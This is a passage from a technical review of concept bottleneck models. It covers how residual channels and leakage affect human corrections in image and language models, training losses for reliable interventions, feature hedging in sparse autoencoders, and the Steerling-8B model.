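The residual model also responds to corrections. With all 22 bird concepts corrected, its accuracy exceeded 90%, above the 84.9% that a linear head can reach from the true concept values alone, so the residual was still contributing. The concept embedding model was slightly more accurate when a person corrected every concept, but the residual model was more accurate when a person corrected only a few.

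The task loss does little to keep corrections effective, as a test with 500 residual variables instead of 20 shows. Without the extra loss, correcting the bird concepts left accuracy almost unchanged, as in the black-wing model whose channel carries the whole answer. Adding that loss made the model respond to corrections about as well as it had with 20 variables. Both versions updated their residuals through the covariance, so this update alone didn't keep corrections effective. The experiments don't include a version without the update, so they don't show how much it contributes.

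The covariance also takes more computation as the channel grows. With 22 concepts, going from 20 to 500 residual variables raises the number of distinct entries in the covariance matrix from 903 to 136,503, and the model predicts a new matrix for every image. Marcou and colleagues add that a concept and a residual may vary together across images but have almost no covariance within a single image, in which case correcting the concept would barely change the residual.

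### Correlated and independent residuals

Marcou and colleagues want residuals that are neither independent of the concepts nor redundant with them, because a correction can't update an independent residual and a redundant one adds nothing. Other researchers have tried to separate the residual channel from the concepts completely, so that each piece of information is in only one of them.

Independence alone doesn't make corrections work. Suppose r records whether a bird's two properties match, so that it is 1 for birds with both black wings and a forked tail, or with neither. This r is independent of wing colour, and the head can compute the tail from wing colour and r together, so both losses are zero. In the evening photograph, the encoder classifies the wings as brown and the tail as forked, and sets r to 0. When a person changes the wing to black, r stays at 0, so the head now wrongly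 predicts a plain tail.

Debot and Marra argue that separation isn't necessary either, because a head that ignores the channel will base its answer on the concepts whatever the channel contains. Separation can also reduce accuracy. If the channel determines which rule to apply and the concepts hold all the relevant information, making the channel independent of the concepts makes the choice of rule random.

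A correlated residual gives more clues to what it might mean. If a residual in the animal model rises and falls with "flippers", someone could guess that it represents living in water. Marcou and colleagues found that residual variables differed in how they covaried with the concepts, but that these patterns also changed from image to image. They leave interpreting the residuals to future work. Kalampalikis and colleagues found no clear structure in the correlations between their channel and the concepts.

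Correlations are also of limited use here. They make it easier to guess a name for the residual, but they describe the part of it that the vocabulary already covers. If a residual has a correlation of 0.8 with the "flippers" score, a linear function of that score explains 64% of the residual's variance, and the other 36% may be the part that makes up for the missing concept. The correlation also makes a prediction harder to explain, since flippers could have influenced the answer through the named unit, the residual or both. Among images with identical concept values, those that activate the residual most would give better evidence of what is missing.

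### Unfamiliar images

A channel that works well on familiar images can do harm when the images change. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) compared corrections on ordinary bird photographs with corrections on similar ones with random noise added. People could still recognise the concepts in the noisy photographs, so an expert could still supply the true values.

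In an ordinary bottleneck, correcting every concept replaces all the units with fixed values. The head then receives nothing from the image, so accuracy ends at the same level with or without noise. In a concept embedding model, accuracy remained much lower on noisy photographs even after every concept was corrected. The vectors that a correction selects still depend on the image, and with noise they differed visibly from those the head was trained on. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. Residual channels can have the same problem because they also continue to pass on information from the image.

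They propose a minimum standard called bounded intervenability, which requires a model, after a correction, to be at least as accurate as the best classifier that knows only the corrected concepts. Suppose noise makes r useless in the black-wing example. With the wing corrected, a model that uses r only for the tail still gets half of the species right, which meets the standard. A model that reads the species from r gets only a quarter right, because correcting the wing doesn't change its prediction. Corrections had no effect on clear photographs either, but the model's accuracy was perfect there, so the fault was easy to miss.

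Their remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept two vectors that are the same for every image, one for "present" and one for "absent". It then adds a residual vector r(x) that depends on the image, scaled by the model's confidence in the concept:

fixed vector + (1 − H(p)) × r(x)

H(p) is the entropy of the concept's predicted probability in bits. The residual keeps 92% of its strength at p = 0.99 and 71% at p = 0.95, and it disappears at p = 0.5. The idea relies on the observation that concept predictions were much less certain on noisy photographs. After training, a further step calibrates the probabilities to reflect the model's actual uncertainty. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report higher accuracy than strong alternatives on both familiar and unfamiliar images, with complete and incomplete vocabularies.

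The scaling uses uncertainty about a named concept to estimate how reliable the unnamed information is, and this estimate can be wrong in both directions. If the encoder is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image, the residual stays at nearly full strength. If the wing is hidden in a familiar photograph but the tail is clearly visible, p is near 0.5, and the model discards the tail information it needs.

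## Training for reliable corrections when information is missing

A residual channel can supply information that the vocabulary leaves out, but ordinary training does little to make the head respond properly when a person corrects a named unit. In 2026, researchers proposed adding two terms to the training loss that directly reward proper responses. One applies when a person has corrected every concept, and the other applies when the person has corrected only some of them.

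### The argument for allowing leakage

Most earlier work, including that of Parisini and colleagues, treats leakage as a fault to measure and reduce, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that designers should allow it and control where the model stores the extra information. He reasons that when the vocabulary is incomplete, a model needs information beyond the concepts to be as accurate as the input allows. He also cites user studies in which people valued interpretability but cared more about accuracy.

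In *Position*, the slides for the paper, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) sorts the objections to leakage into three groups: corrections may have unpredictable effects, explanations may no longer match the model's reasoning, and the model may learn unsafe or unfair shortcuts. He disputes only the first two. He considers shortcuts a legitimate concern, but one that applies to neural networks in general.

### Sufficiency and localisation

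Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Both assume that each concept's representation splits into a part C̄_i that a correction replaces and a part R_i that it leaves unchanged.

sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

localisation: I(Y;C̄_i|R_i,Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y;C_i|C_−i)

R stands for all the untouched parts, and −i means every concept except i. Sufficiency requires the untouched parts to hold all the information about the answer that the vocabulary leaves out. Localisation requires the replaceable part to add as much information about the answer as the concept's true value would add to the true values of the other concepts.

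The leaking "black wing" unit can't meet the first condition because it is a single number, so correcting it also erases the information it carries about the tail. When units are single numbers, leakage can be benign only if the missing information is stored outside them, for example in a residual channel.

To apply the conditions to a channel, suppose the encoder gets the wing colour wrong in 10% of photographs but always recognises the tail. An unnamed value r can supply the tail by holding the tail itself, the whole predicted species, or, as in the earlier evening-photograph example, whether the predicted wing colour and the tail match. The table shows how far each arrangement falls short of the two conditions.

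| What r holds | Where the head gets the wing colour | Sufficiency shortfall | Localisation shortfall | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | wing unit | 0 bits | 0.47 bits | 90% | 100% |
| Match | wing unit | 0.47 bits | 0 bits | 90% | 90% |
| Predicted species | r | 0 bits | 1 bit | 90% | 90% |
| Predicted species | wing unit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 90% | 100% |

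The design in which r holds the tail and the one in which r holds the match each miss one condition by 0.47 bits, but corrections help only when r holds the tail. In the match design, the encoder computes r from the mistaken wing colour, so the head infers the wrong tail when someone corrects the wing. The two designs in which r holds the species have identical representations, so only the head determines whether corrections work.

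Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that no property of the representation can guarantee useful corrections, because they also depend on the head, but he considers benign leakage necessary for a model to be both accurate and correctable. The bottom row is a counterexample for localisation. The wing unit adds nothing to what r already holds, but corrections work because the head ignores the copy in r. This fits Debot and Marra's argument that the channel doesn't have to be separate from the concepts.

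### Training on fully corrected concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga's training loss, L_int, is the average task loss after every concept has been set to its true value:

L_int = E[ L_y( f(g(x | C := c)), y ) ]

The designer adds L_int to the usual joint loss with a weight λ_int. Independent training is the extreme case, in which the head sees only true concept values. Adding this term to a concept embedding model lengthened training by about 10%.

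His proof that L_int promotes sufficiency is short. For a fixed encoder, the best possible head has an expected cross-entropy of

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

The first term on the right depends only on the vocabulary and the data. Training can therefore lower L_int only by increasing I(Y;R|C), the missing information that remains after a correction. The proof assumes that corrections do not change R and that the head can represent the exact probabilities.

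In the black-wing example, L_int can reach zero in the two designs where corrections work and is at least 0.325 nats in the other two, so it distinguishes the two groups better than the two conditions do. But this depends on the encoder making mistakes during training. If the encoder recognised every wing in the training photographs, L_int could be zero in all four designs, even though the model might still make mistakes on evening photographs later.

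Espinosa Zarlenga gives another reason training might find a good solution. Neural networks tend to learn the simpler of two equally accurate solutions, and he argues that using a concept where the correction supplies it is simpler than encoding a second copy elsewhere. He tested this by training an ordinary network without any concept loss. He chose 22 neurons in its second-to-last layer and overwrote them with true concept values when computing L_int. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the neurons came to predict their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%.

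This supports his hypothesis, but it also shows that a user could improve this network's answers by overwriting a neuron whose original value was a poor guide to the concept. The network's AUC of 80.8% is well below the figure of about 94% for units trained on concept labels.

### The experiment with 22 bird concepts

His main experiment used the bird vocabulary reduced to 22 concepts. The hybrid model has 22 named units and 500 unnamed activations, all of which feed a linear head. He compared it with an independently trained soft model that has only the named units. For the hybrid, he chose λ_int = 5, which gave the highest validation accuracy averaged over different numbers of corrections.

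| Model | Task accuracy | Concept AUC | Shared top-five weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 47.61% | 93.90% | 4.45 |
| Hybrid with L_int | 73.31% | 93.65% | 4.31 |
| Hybrid without L_int | – | – | 2.01 |

The last column gives the average number of activations that have one of the five largest weights for a species in both that model and an independent model. The independent model's figure is the overlap between two training runs.

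Correcting concepts improved the hybrid model only when it was trained with L_int. Its accuracy then rose with each batch of corrections, and after several it exceeded the independent model's accuracy with all 22 concepts corrected. The unnamed activations must therefore have kept contributing after the corrections. This is good evidence that leakage doesn't always spoil interventions.

Corrections were originally unreliable partly because the concept set was incomplete. With all 112 concepts, the same kinds of model responded to corrections even when trained without L_int, although some improved only slightly.

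Models whose extra information survives a correction gave similar results on four further datasets. One of these has 717 kinds of scene with only about 20 images each, so a large channel could memorise the training images. On that dataset, Espinosa Zarlenga also tested models that randomly dropped 75% of the unnamed activations during training, so that the head would rely more on the concepts.

On animal photographs with 9 of the 85 concepts, L_int made joint soft models without a channel more accurate than independent models before any correction, but they lost accuracy as corrections overwrote their units. Correcting the leaking wing unit also lowers accuracy, and L_int can't prevent this because no head can exceed 50% accuracy from the true wing colour alone.

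The wing unit has a perfect AUC even though it leaks, so the similar concept AUCs don't rule out extra information in the hybrid's named units.

### What the largest weights leave out

Espinosa Zarlenga uses the overlap in weights to argue that the hybrid model uses concepts much as the independent model does. The result also holds for lists with more or fewer than five entries. He asks why people who consider the independent model interpretable would not say the same of the hybrid.

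The overlap is evidence that both heads rank the concepts similarly, but it is weak evidence of how much the unnamed activations contribute together. Suppose the five largest weights for a species are all 2, each of the 500 unnamed activations has a weight of 0.1, and all activations lie between 0 and 1. The five concepts can change the species' score by at most 10, while the unnamed activations can change it by up to 50 if they all rise or fall together.

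The size of a weight also depends on the scale of its activation. If an unnamed activation becomes ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller, the model gives the same answers, but the activation ranks lower. Soft concept units can't exceed 1, but the unnamed activations have no such limit.

The accuracies are more informative. The independent model reached 47.6% accuracy using concept predictions about as good as the hybrid's. If the hybrid's concept predictions support no higher accuracy than that, switching off its 500 unnamed activations would change at least a quarter of its answers. Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score would measure that share directly. Kalampalikis and colleagues' measure of how much the concepts contribute compared with the unnamed activations offers another check.

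In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model's displayed concepts account for its answers. They trained a linear classifier on only the concept probabilities of a concept embedding model. The classifier identified 69.7% of the birds, compared with 76.9% for the model itself. When they trained the model on concept labels for individual photographs, the gap widened, with the classifier at 52.2% and the model at 67.5%.

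They also blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. The blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases but lowered the concept's probability by only 0.034 on average. A user watching that probability would see almost no sign of what had changed the prediction.

### Explaining the answer and explaining the model

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete vocabulary limits every concept-based model. He argues that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either, and is much less accurate. Experts often give partial explanations too. He sees no reason to prefer the less accurate model.

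A user may want an explanation of the bird or of the model's decision, and this reply combines the two. In the black-wing example, an exact wing unit supplies 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the species, whether or not the model also has a channel for the tail, so it explains the same amount about the bird in both models. But without the channel, the user can see everything the head used, including that it had no evidence for choosing between two species, while with the channel, the user can't see why the model chose the fork-tailed one.

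The reply is convincing for someone who mainly wants accurate answers and occasional corrections, but less so for a clinician who has to check the grounds for a recommendation. With a less accurate model, she can at least see that it lacks evidence about metastases. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign, but want designers to identify where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

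### A proof that corrections can do harm

Verghese and colleagues, with Espinosa Zarlenga as a co-author, tested whether sufficiency and localisation are enough to make corrections safe. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_S is the average task loss after correcting S and R_∅ is the loss before any correction. Endpoint harm is the harm from correcting every concept, and partial harm is the harm from correcting only some. Negative harm means that the corrections helped.

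Their Theorem 1 concerns models that meet localisation exactly and sufficiency as closely as one likes. It states that correcting a concept in such a model can still raise the average squared error by any amount. The proof uses the match design from the black-wing example, with a numerical answer in place of the species:

Y = C + bU

C is 1 for black wings, U is 1 for a forked tail, and b is a number above 1. The encoder gets the wing colour wrong with probability p. When it does, the head uses the wrong wing colour but gets the tail right, so its error is 1. Correction fixes the wing colour but makes the head misread the tail, which raises the error to b. The average squared error therefore rises from p to b²p, so the harm is (b² − 1)p.

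With p = 1% and b = 10, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. But the answer is wrong for 1% of birds both before and after correction. The harm is unbounded only because b, and with it the scale of the answer, can grow without limit. Dividing the harm by the variance of Y, which is (1 + b²)/4, removes the scale and gives

4p(b² − 1)/(b² + 1)

This is always less than 4p. In this construction the sufficiency shortfall also depends only on p, so making the shortfall small makes the rescaled harm small too.

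The result is more worrying for a classifier trained with cross-entropy. In the match design, an ideal head learns that the wing unit and r together always give the right tail. When a correction breaks that relationship, the head assigns the right species zero probability, so the loss is infinite at any scale, although accuracy still doesn't change.

The theorem shows that approximately meeting the two conditions doesn't limit the harm, at least when harm is measured by loss. It doesn't show that L_int fails, because the example has only one concept. L_int is therefore exactly the loss after the harmful correction, and training with it would penalise this design.

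The theorem also assumes that r stays fixed. The model of Marcou and colleagues updates its residuals after a correction, which could in principle repair the match design. If a photograph clearly shows a forked tail, black wings would mean a match, so correcting the wing should also change r. But such updates can also mislead, and on the animal photographs the first few corrections slightly lowered the model's concept AUC before further corrections raised it.

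### Harm along the way

L_int covers only the fully corrected model, so it can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose the task is to count how many of two parts, wing and back, are black. A bird has a black wing and a brown back, and the encoder outputs 0.6 for "black wing" and 0.4 for "black back". The head adds these and gets 1, the correct count.

If a person corrects only the wing, the sum becomes 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, and if she corrects only the back, it becomes 0.6. Either correction alone raises the squared error from 0 to 0.16, and the error returns to 0 only when she corrects the other concept. L_int is zero for this bird even though the first correction makes the prediction worse in either order.

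This vocabulary is complete, so partial harm can occur even when no concepts are missing. A residual channel gives it more ways to occur, because the head may learn to use the unnamed activations to offset typical concept errors. Verghese and colleagues suggest that corrections then produce combinations of concepts and residuals that did not occur in training.

Their remedy, L_mono, penalises each correction that makes the loss worse:

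L_mono = E[ max(0, loss after correcting one more concept − loss before) ]

Fifty concepts have about 10¹⁵ subsets, so checking every possible step is impractical. Instead, the method samples five steps for each batch of training images. For each step, it draws the number of concepts that are already correct, picks that many at random, and adds one more. L_mono adjusts the head and the unnamed activations but can't change the concept predictions directly. Without that restriction, concept errors increased in the synthetic experiments.

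Those experiments used between 2 and 15 unnamed concepts and five named ones, so Verghese and colleagues could check all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 orders. Without either loss, 84% of orders were harmful. L_int made the endpoint beneficial on average but left partial harm. Adding L_mono cut the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%, although L_mono alone reduced endpoint harm less than L_int did. Moderate weights for the two losses changed accuracy by at most 0.043 percentage points.

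### Eighty bird vocabularies

Verghese and colleagues then trained three hybrid models on each of the 80 bird vocabularies they had scored for incompleteness, which had 50 concepts each. They trained one model without extra losses, one with L_int, and one with both L_int and L_mono. All the models took image embeddings from a frozen CLIP network as input and had 32 unnamed activations. Each model was tested on the same 512 random orders of correction.

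| Training | Endpoint harm | Largest partial harm | Harmful orders | Task accuracy | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra loss | 0.0198 | – | – | 77.94% | 0.1410 |
| L_int | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.21% | 0.1558 |
| L_int and L_mono | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.11% | 0.1461 |

L_int removed the average endpoint harm, but in 91.2% of correction orders the loss still rose more than 10⁻⁸ above its starting value at some intermediate point. Adding L_mono lowered this share to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy. The measure includes negligible rises above the starting loss but excludes corrections that only undo part of an earlier gain.

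The size of the harm therefore matters as much as its frequency, and here the harm is small. If a model gives the right species a probability of 50%, a harm of 0.0054 nats would lower that to 49.7%, and a harm of 0.0004 nats would lower it to 49.98%. But these harms are averages over 2,374 test images, so small gains on many images could mask large harm on a few.

The benefit is just as small. With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts would raise the same 50% to only about 50.1%. If a head didn't use its concepts, corrections would do no harm because they wouldn't change its answers, and L_mono would be zero. Low harm is therefore a good sign only if corrections also improve the answers noticeably, so designers should report both harm and benefit.

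Concept error, the average squared difference between predicted and true values, also rose when L_int was added, and L_mono reversed only part of the rise. The error may have risen because L_int makes the head rely more on the named units, which gives task errors more influence on the encoder. If so, some of the additional error could be information about the species. Measuring the units' concepts-task leakage would show whether it is.

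### What a correction contains

The two studies report different benefits from corrections partly because they use different "true" values. Espinosa Zarlenga uses the majority labels for each species, while Verghese and colleagues use one annotator's labels for each photograph. Saralajew and colleagues found that the two kinds of label match for only about 82% of image–concept pairs, and for about 84% when the annotator was certain.

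A species-level correction describes the species, so it can give the wing colour even when the wing is out of view. A photograph-level correction may repeat an annotator's mistake. The true values of all 112 usual concepts are enough to identify every bird when the labels are species-level, but Saralajew and colleagues' best classifier reached only 37.5% accuracy with photograph-level labels. Corrections could therefore help much less in the study of 80 vocabularies, which used photograph-level labels.

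When part of an object is hidden, correcting a concept can do harm even if the model had predicted it correctly. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes a test on birds whose concepts the model had already predicted perfectly. The corrections set concepts for invisible parts to "no", so a Black Tern with its wings out of view was marked as not having black wings. Task error rose to more than seven times its original level. Using each species' majority labels reduced the error, but misdescribed birds that look different from most of their species.

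The studies also differ in how many attributes they correct at once. Espinosa Zarlenga corrects a whole group, such as all wing colours, whereas Verghese and colleagues correct one attribute at a time. If the encoder mistakes black wings for brown and someone corrects only "black wing", the head's input marks the wings as both black and brown. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that such implausible states may account for some of the partial harm. An interface that corrects groups together would avoid many of these states without changing the training.

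Label quality also complicates the finding that harm increases with incompleteness. In the bird data, an increase of one standard deviation in the incompleteness score was associated with increases of 0.13 standard deviations in endpoint harm, 0.08 in the largest partial harm and 0.19 in the share of harmful orders. Careless labels alone could produce this pattern, because they raise the score and make corrections less reliable. But endpoint harm and the share of harmful orders also increased in the synthetic data, which has no label errors, as the unnamed concepts mattered more. The largest partial harm increased only in the bird data, so it is less clear that missing concepts increase it.

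Real users will probably start by correcting the concepts that look wrong or are easiest to judge, rather than correcting them in random order. Verghese and colleagues leave such strategies to future work. Both losses also apply only to training images, so a model that responds well to corrections on familiar photographs could still be affected by the leakage poisoning that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found on noisy ones.

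## Incomplete vocabularies in language models

A long enough list of features might cover everything that distinguishes 200 bird species. Nobody can write such a list for a language model, because the model must predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in any text it might be given. Concept vocabularies for text usually name broad properties such as topic or tone, which barely narrow down the next token.

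*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) reports figures that can be used to roughly estimate the gap. One of its vocabularies names four news topics. For news text written by an ordinary language model, it reports a perplexity of 12.5. This means that a model predicting each token from the preceding words has about as much uncertainty as a choice among 12.5 equally likely tokens, or 3.6 bits. Knowing only the topic, without the preceding words, would leave far more uncertainty. If that were 10 bits, I(Y;X|C) would be about 6.4 bits per token, compared with 1 bit for the whole black-wing task.

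### Classifying text

Text classification is closer to the bird task, since a fixed list could plausibly cover what separates good reviews from bad ones. Sun and colleagues ask ChatGPT to list concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews. A sentence-embedding model then scores how closely each training text matches each concept. The researchers train the named units to reproduce these scores, then train a linear head to predict the class from the units. Because the units are trained first, classification errors don't affect them.

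The class labels also reach the units through Automatic Concept Correction, a step before training that sets a concept's score to zero for every text outside that concept's class. A positive review that complains about prices therefore gets a zero for "overpriced", and the concept's label comes to mean "overpriced, and the review is negative". A leakage score that compares the unit with its label would miss this, as it would with the labels of the image model VLG-CBM.

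The step raised accuracy on all four of Sun and colleagues' datasets, by 3.6 percentage points on average. On Yelp reviews, accuracy rose from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above the 97.8% of an ordinary network. Sun and colleagues attribute the gains to correcting inaccurate scores. That may be right, but the step would also raise accuracy by adding class information, and accuracy alone can't separate the two effects.

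Switching off the "overpriced" unit changed the prediction for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 2,162 of these reviews (79%) as clearly describing something as overpriced. For the other 564, that model may have missed the complaint, or the unit may respond to negative reviews in general. Running the same test on a unit trained without the correction step would help distinguish these explanations.

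### Generating text

To generate text, Sun and colleagues add unnamed neurons beside the named units, because no list of concepts could supply everything the next token depends on. As with residual channels in image models, these neurons can also carry the topic, and the final layer can then predict the next token without using the named units.

Their remedy trains two parts of the network against each other. A linear classifier tries to predict the concept from the unnamed neurons, while the unnamed neurons learn to leave it with no preference. They do this by minimising

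L_e = Σ_k p_k log p_k

where p_k is the probability that the classifier gives to concept k. With four topics, the lowest possible value is −ln 4, or about −1.39, which requires a probability of 25% for each topic. The classifier plays no part once training ends.

Sun and colleagues built these models from the language model Llama3-8B and tested whether raising a named unit changes the generated text. They set the unit for the wanted class to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100-token samples without a prompt, and had another network classify them. Steerability is the share of samples classified into the wanted class. The chance column in the table assumes that unsteered samples would be spread equally across the classes.

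| Dataset | Classes | Chance | Steerability without adversarial training | Steerability with it | Perplexity without it | Perplexity with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 59.2 | 116.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| News (AG News) | 4 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 14 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 35.1 | 37.6 |

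Adversarial training greatly improved steerability on every dataset, which is good evidence that the unnamed neurons had been carrying the concept. Sun and colleagues describe steerability without this training as close to random, which fits the film reviews. On news, however, steerability was twice the chance level, so the named units already had some influence there.

Concept accuracy barely reflects the effect of adversarial training on steerability. On the encyclopedia topics, accuracy was 99.3% without adversarial training and 99.2% with it, while steerability rose from 0.21 to 0.76. Text quality changed little except on film reviews, where perplexity nearly doubled. Sun and colleagues consider such differences unimportant because perplexity can reach about 500 when text stops being fluent. An ordinary fine-tuned model had a perplexity of 84.7 on the film reviews and 6.6 on the Yelp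 reviews, so the loss in text quality relative to that model also varies a lot.

Correcting a bird's wing colour gives a model the true value, but a user who steers text is making a request, because text that doesn't exist yet has no true topic. Espinosa Zarlenga regards interventions as a way to give a model high-level hints as well as to correct its mistakes, and steering is such a hint. The lack of a true topic also means that the intervention score, which compares a corrected model with a head trained on true concept values, has no direct counterpart for text generated without a prompt.

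### What the adversary can miss

A linear classifier detects only some of the ways neurons can store a concept. Suppose two unnamed neurons each take the value +1 or −1, and the model uses them to choose between two sport words and two business words.

| Next word | Topic | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal | sport | +1 | +1 |
| match | sport | −1 | −1 |
| profit | business | +1 | −1 |
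| shares | business | −1 | +1 |

If the four words are equally common, each neuron averages zero for both topics, and the best linear classifier can only give each topic a probability of 50%. The final layer is also linear, but it has separate weights for each word. When those weights are +3 or −3, matching the signs in the word's row, the layer gives the intended word a probability of 99.5%. The unnamed neurons therefore completely determine the topic, but the adversary can't detect it.

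Steering such a model would still work if the "sport" unit were raised far enough, because raising it adds to the scores of both sport words until they overtake "profit". A setting of 100 might be enough where a small change would have no effect. A model can therefore be highly steerable at one extreme setting and still carry a good deal of hidden topic information, so a designer should also report how steerability changes across milder settings.

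Adversarial training may also move unnamed information into the named units. A neuron that distinguishes football from tennis reveals that the text is about sport, so the adversary penalises it if its value differs from those typical of other topics. Training could avoid the penalty by giving the neuron a different meaning for each topic, such as football in sport and banking in business, or by storing the distinction in the named units, which the adversary doesn't receive as input.

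The concept loss allows named units to carry unnamed information. It is a cross-entropy over all the named units together, and in its usual form it depends only on the differences between their outputs. For the four news topics, outputs of 9, 1, 1 and 1 have the same concept loss as 12, 4, 4 and 4. The shared shift of 3 could represent football, and the concept loss would not discourage this at any weight. Sun and colleagues penalise large weights from named units to tokens, which limits how much the final layer can use the shift. Their accuracy, steerability and perplexity figures don't show whether the named units carry information in this way.

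Researchers can test whether named units carry unnamed information by taking texts that people have labelled with the same topic and checking whether the units together predict a property the vocabulary doesn't name, such as the kind of sport. Testing each unit separately could miss part of a shift they share, because each unit's output also varies with how clearly a text belongs to its topic.

Sun and colleagues built a chatbot with four named units, for harmless and harmful requests and for harmless and toxic replies. It recognised toxic requests with 99.96% accuracy, and steering its replies worked 91% of the time. These results support using the chatbot to detect toxic requests and steering its replies through the units, but they don't show that the "harmful request" unit carries only information about harmfulness.

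### Keeping known and unknown parts at right angles

Ismail and colleagues use a geometric penalty in place of an adversary. They first added a concept layer to image generators that represent the whole picture with a single embedding. The layer has one part for known concepts and another for everything unknown, and an orthogonality penalty pushes the two towards right angles. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) extends the approach to models that write proteins as sequences of tokens, one per amino acid. A user can set a concept for the whole protein, while the model still chooses each token separately.

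Enlarging the vocabulary automatically is harder for proteins than for images. Image models can use concept scores from a network trained on pictures and captions, but *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* notes that no good general model exists for predicting protein concepts. The unknown part therefore has to carry the information that the available labels leave out.

Two vectors can be at right angles and still contain the same information. In the black-wing example, let w be +1 for black wings and −1 otherwise, and let the known part be (w, 0) and the unknown part (0, w). Their cosine similarity is zero for every bird, yet both contain w. The head could therefore get the wing colour from the unknown part without using the known part.

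The penalty doesn't keep unnamed information out of the known part either. If t is +1 for a forked tail and −1 for a plain one, the known part could be (w, t, 0) and the unknown part (0, 0, 1). These vectors are also at right angles, and all the information about the tail is in the part named "black wing". Only a concept loss strict enough to fix every number in the known part would rule this out.

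*The Illusion of Control* (2026) contains an extreme case. Its text generator has a vector z with a separate section for each concept axis, and its training loss penalizes cosine similarity between axes. The penalty can't affect training, since it is zero whatever the sections contain, presumably because each section has its own coordinates.

The design also strongly encourages leakage. An encoder computes z from a text, and the generator learns to predict that text token by token while z adjusts its activations at every layer. Anything in z that helps predict the wording lowers the loss, whether or not it belongs to a named concept. The concept loss requires only that classifiers can read the right labels from z.

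New text has no finished version to encode, so z must come from another source. One option is to choose a z to which the concept classifiers assign the wanted labels. *The Illusion of Control* argues that this bare classifier inversion can fail silently. Leakage could be one reason, because if the generator has learned to rely on details of z that the classifiers ignore, a z that satisfies the classifiers may lack those details.

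### Naming units after training

Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts in advance, because people or other models name the features once training is finished. The set of features, called a dictionary, can still be too small, which has an effect similar to leakage.

Take a network with one activation for black wings and one for forked tails, each 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. Half the birds have black wings. Among those, 80% have forked tails, compared with 20% of the others. The dictionary has room for one feature, which is on for black wings and off otherwise, and a constant that it always adds. To minimise the average squared error, the constant must be (0, 0.2) and the feature must add

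(1, 0.8 − 0.2) = (1, 0.6)

The feature that people would name "black wing" therefore also adds 0.6 of a forked tail. This reduces the squared error for the tail from 0.25, the lowest possible with a pure wing feature, to 0.16. Chanin and colleagues (2025) call this effect feature hedging. If someone turns the feature up to steer the network towards black wings, they also push it towards forked tails.

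Here the effect comes entirely from the correlation between wings and tails. If they were independent, the second number would be zero and the feature would be pure. Independence does not prevent leakage in a named unit trained jointly on a task, since the leaking "black wing" unit stores the tail even though the two properties are independent. Storing the tail there improves performance on the task, whereas in the autoencoder it helps reconstruct activations.

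A second feature would let the dictionary represent wing and tail separately, but larger dictionaries have other problems, such as feature splitting, in which a general feature breaks up into narrower ones. A feature for black wings might split into one for glossy black wings and one for dull black wings. Each may be accurate, but neither represents black wings in general.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Every raven has black wings, so an exact dictionary would turn on both "raven" and "black wing" for a picture of a raven. If the "raven" feature includes black wings in its direction, the dictionary can rebuild the same activations with one active feature instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The "black wing" feature then stays off for ravens. A user who checks the pictures where it is on will find black wings in all of them and won't see the ravens it misses.

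These failures differ from leakage because nobody fixed the feature's meaning before training, so there is no true value to compare it with, and the name itself may be wrong. Renaming the hedged feature "black wings, often with a forked tail" makes the description more accurate, but steering with the feature still adds both traits. A designer can measure leakage in such a feature only after choosing a name and labelling examples for it, so the result depends on the name.

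Enlarging a dictionary requires no labels, unlike adding a concept to a predefined vocabulary. But the sparsity penalty then determines how the extra features divide the activations, and these features may not match the concepts people use.

### Steerling-8B

According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, the language model that the company released in 2026 divides its embeddings among about 33,000 predefined, supervised concepts, about 100,000 concepts discovered during training, and a residual channel that holds whatever is left. It generates text by diffusion, refining several tokens over multiple steps, so users can steer whole phrases and not only the next token.

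All three parts reach the output through a linear path, so the score of each candidate token is a sum:

score = Σ (supervised contributions) + Σ (discovered contributions) + remainder

Each concept's contribution to a token's score is its activation multiplied by its weight for that token. If the supervised concepts add 3.0 to the score of "goal", the discovered concepts add 1.5 and the remainder adds 0.5, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. The contributions add up exactly to the score, and a user can change one without retraining the model.

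Turning the contributions into shares requires further choices. If the three parts contribute +3, −2 and +1, the total is 2, so the supervised concepts' share is 150%. Using absolute values instead gives shares of 50%, 33% and 17%. Only differences between tokens' scores affect the output, so a remainder that adds 10 to every token's score would dominate the shares for "goal" without changing the output. Shares are therefore more informative when they describe the difference in score between the chosen token and a plausible alternative.

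An exact sum shows how much passes through each unit but not what the unit carries. If the "sport" activation is 2 for tennis and 4 for football, all of the difference appears in the sum as "sport", even though it distinguishes one sport from the other.

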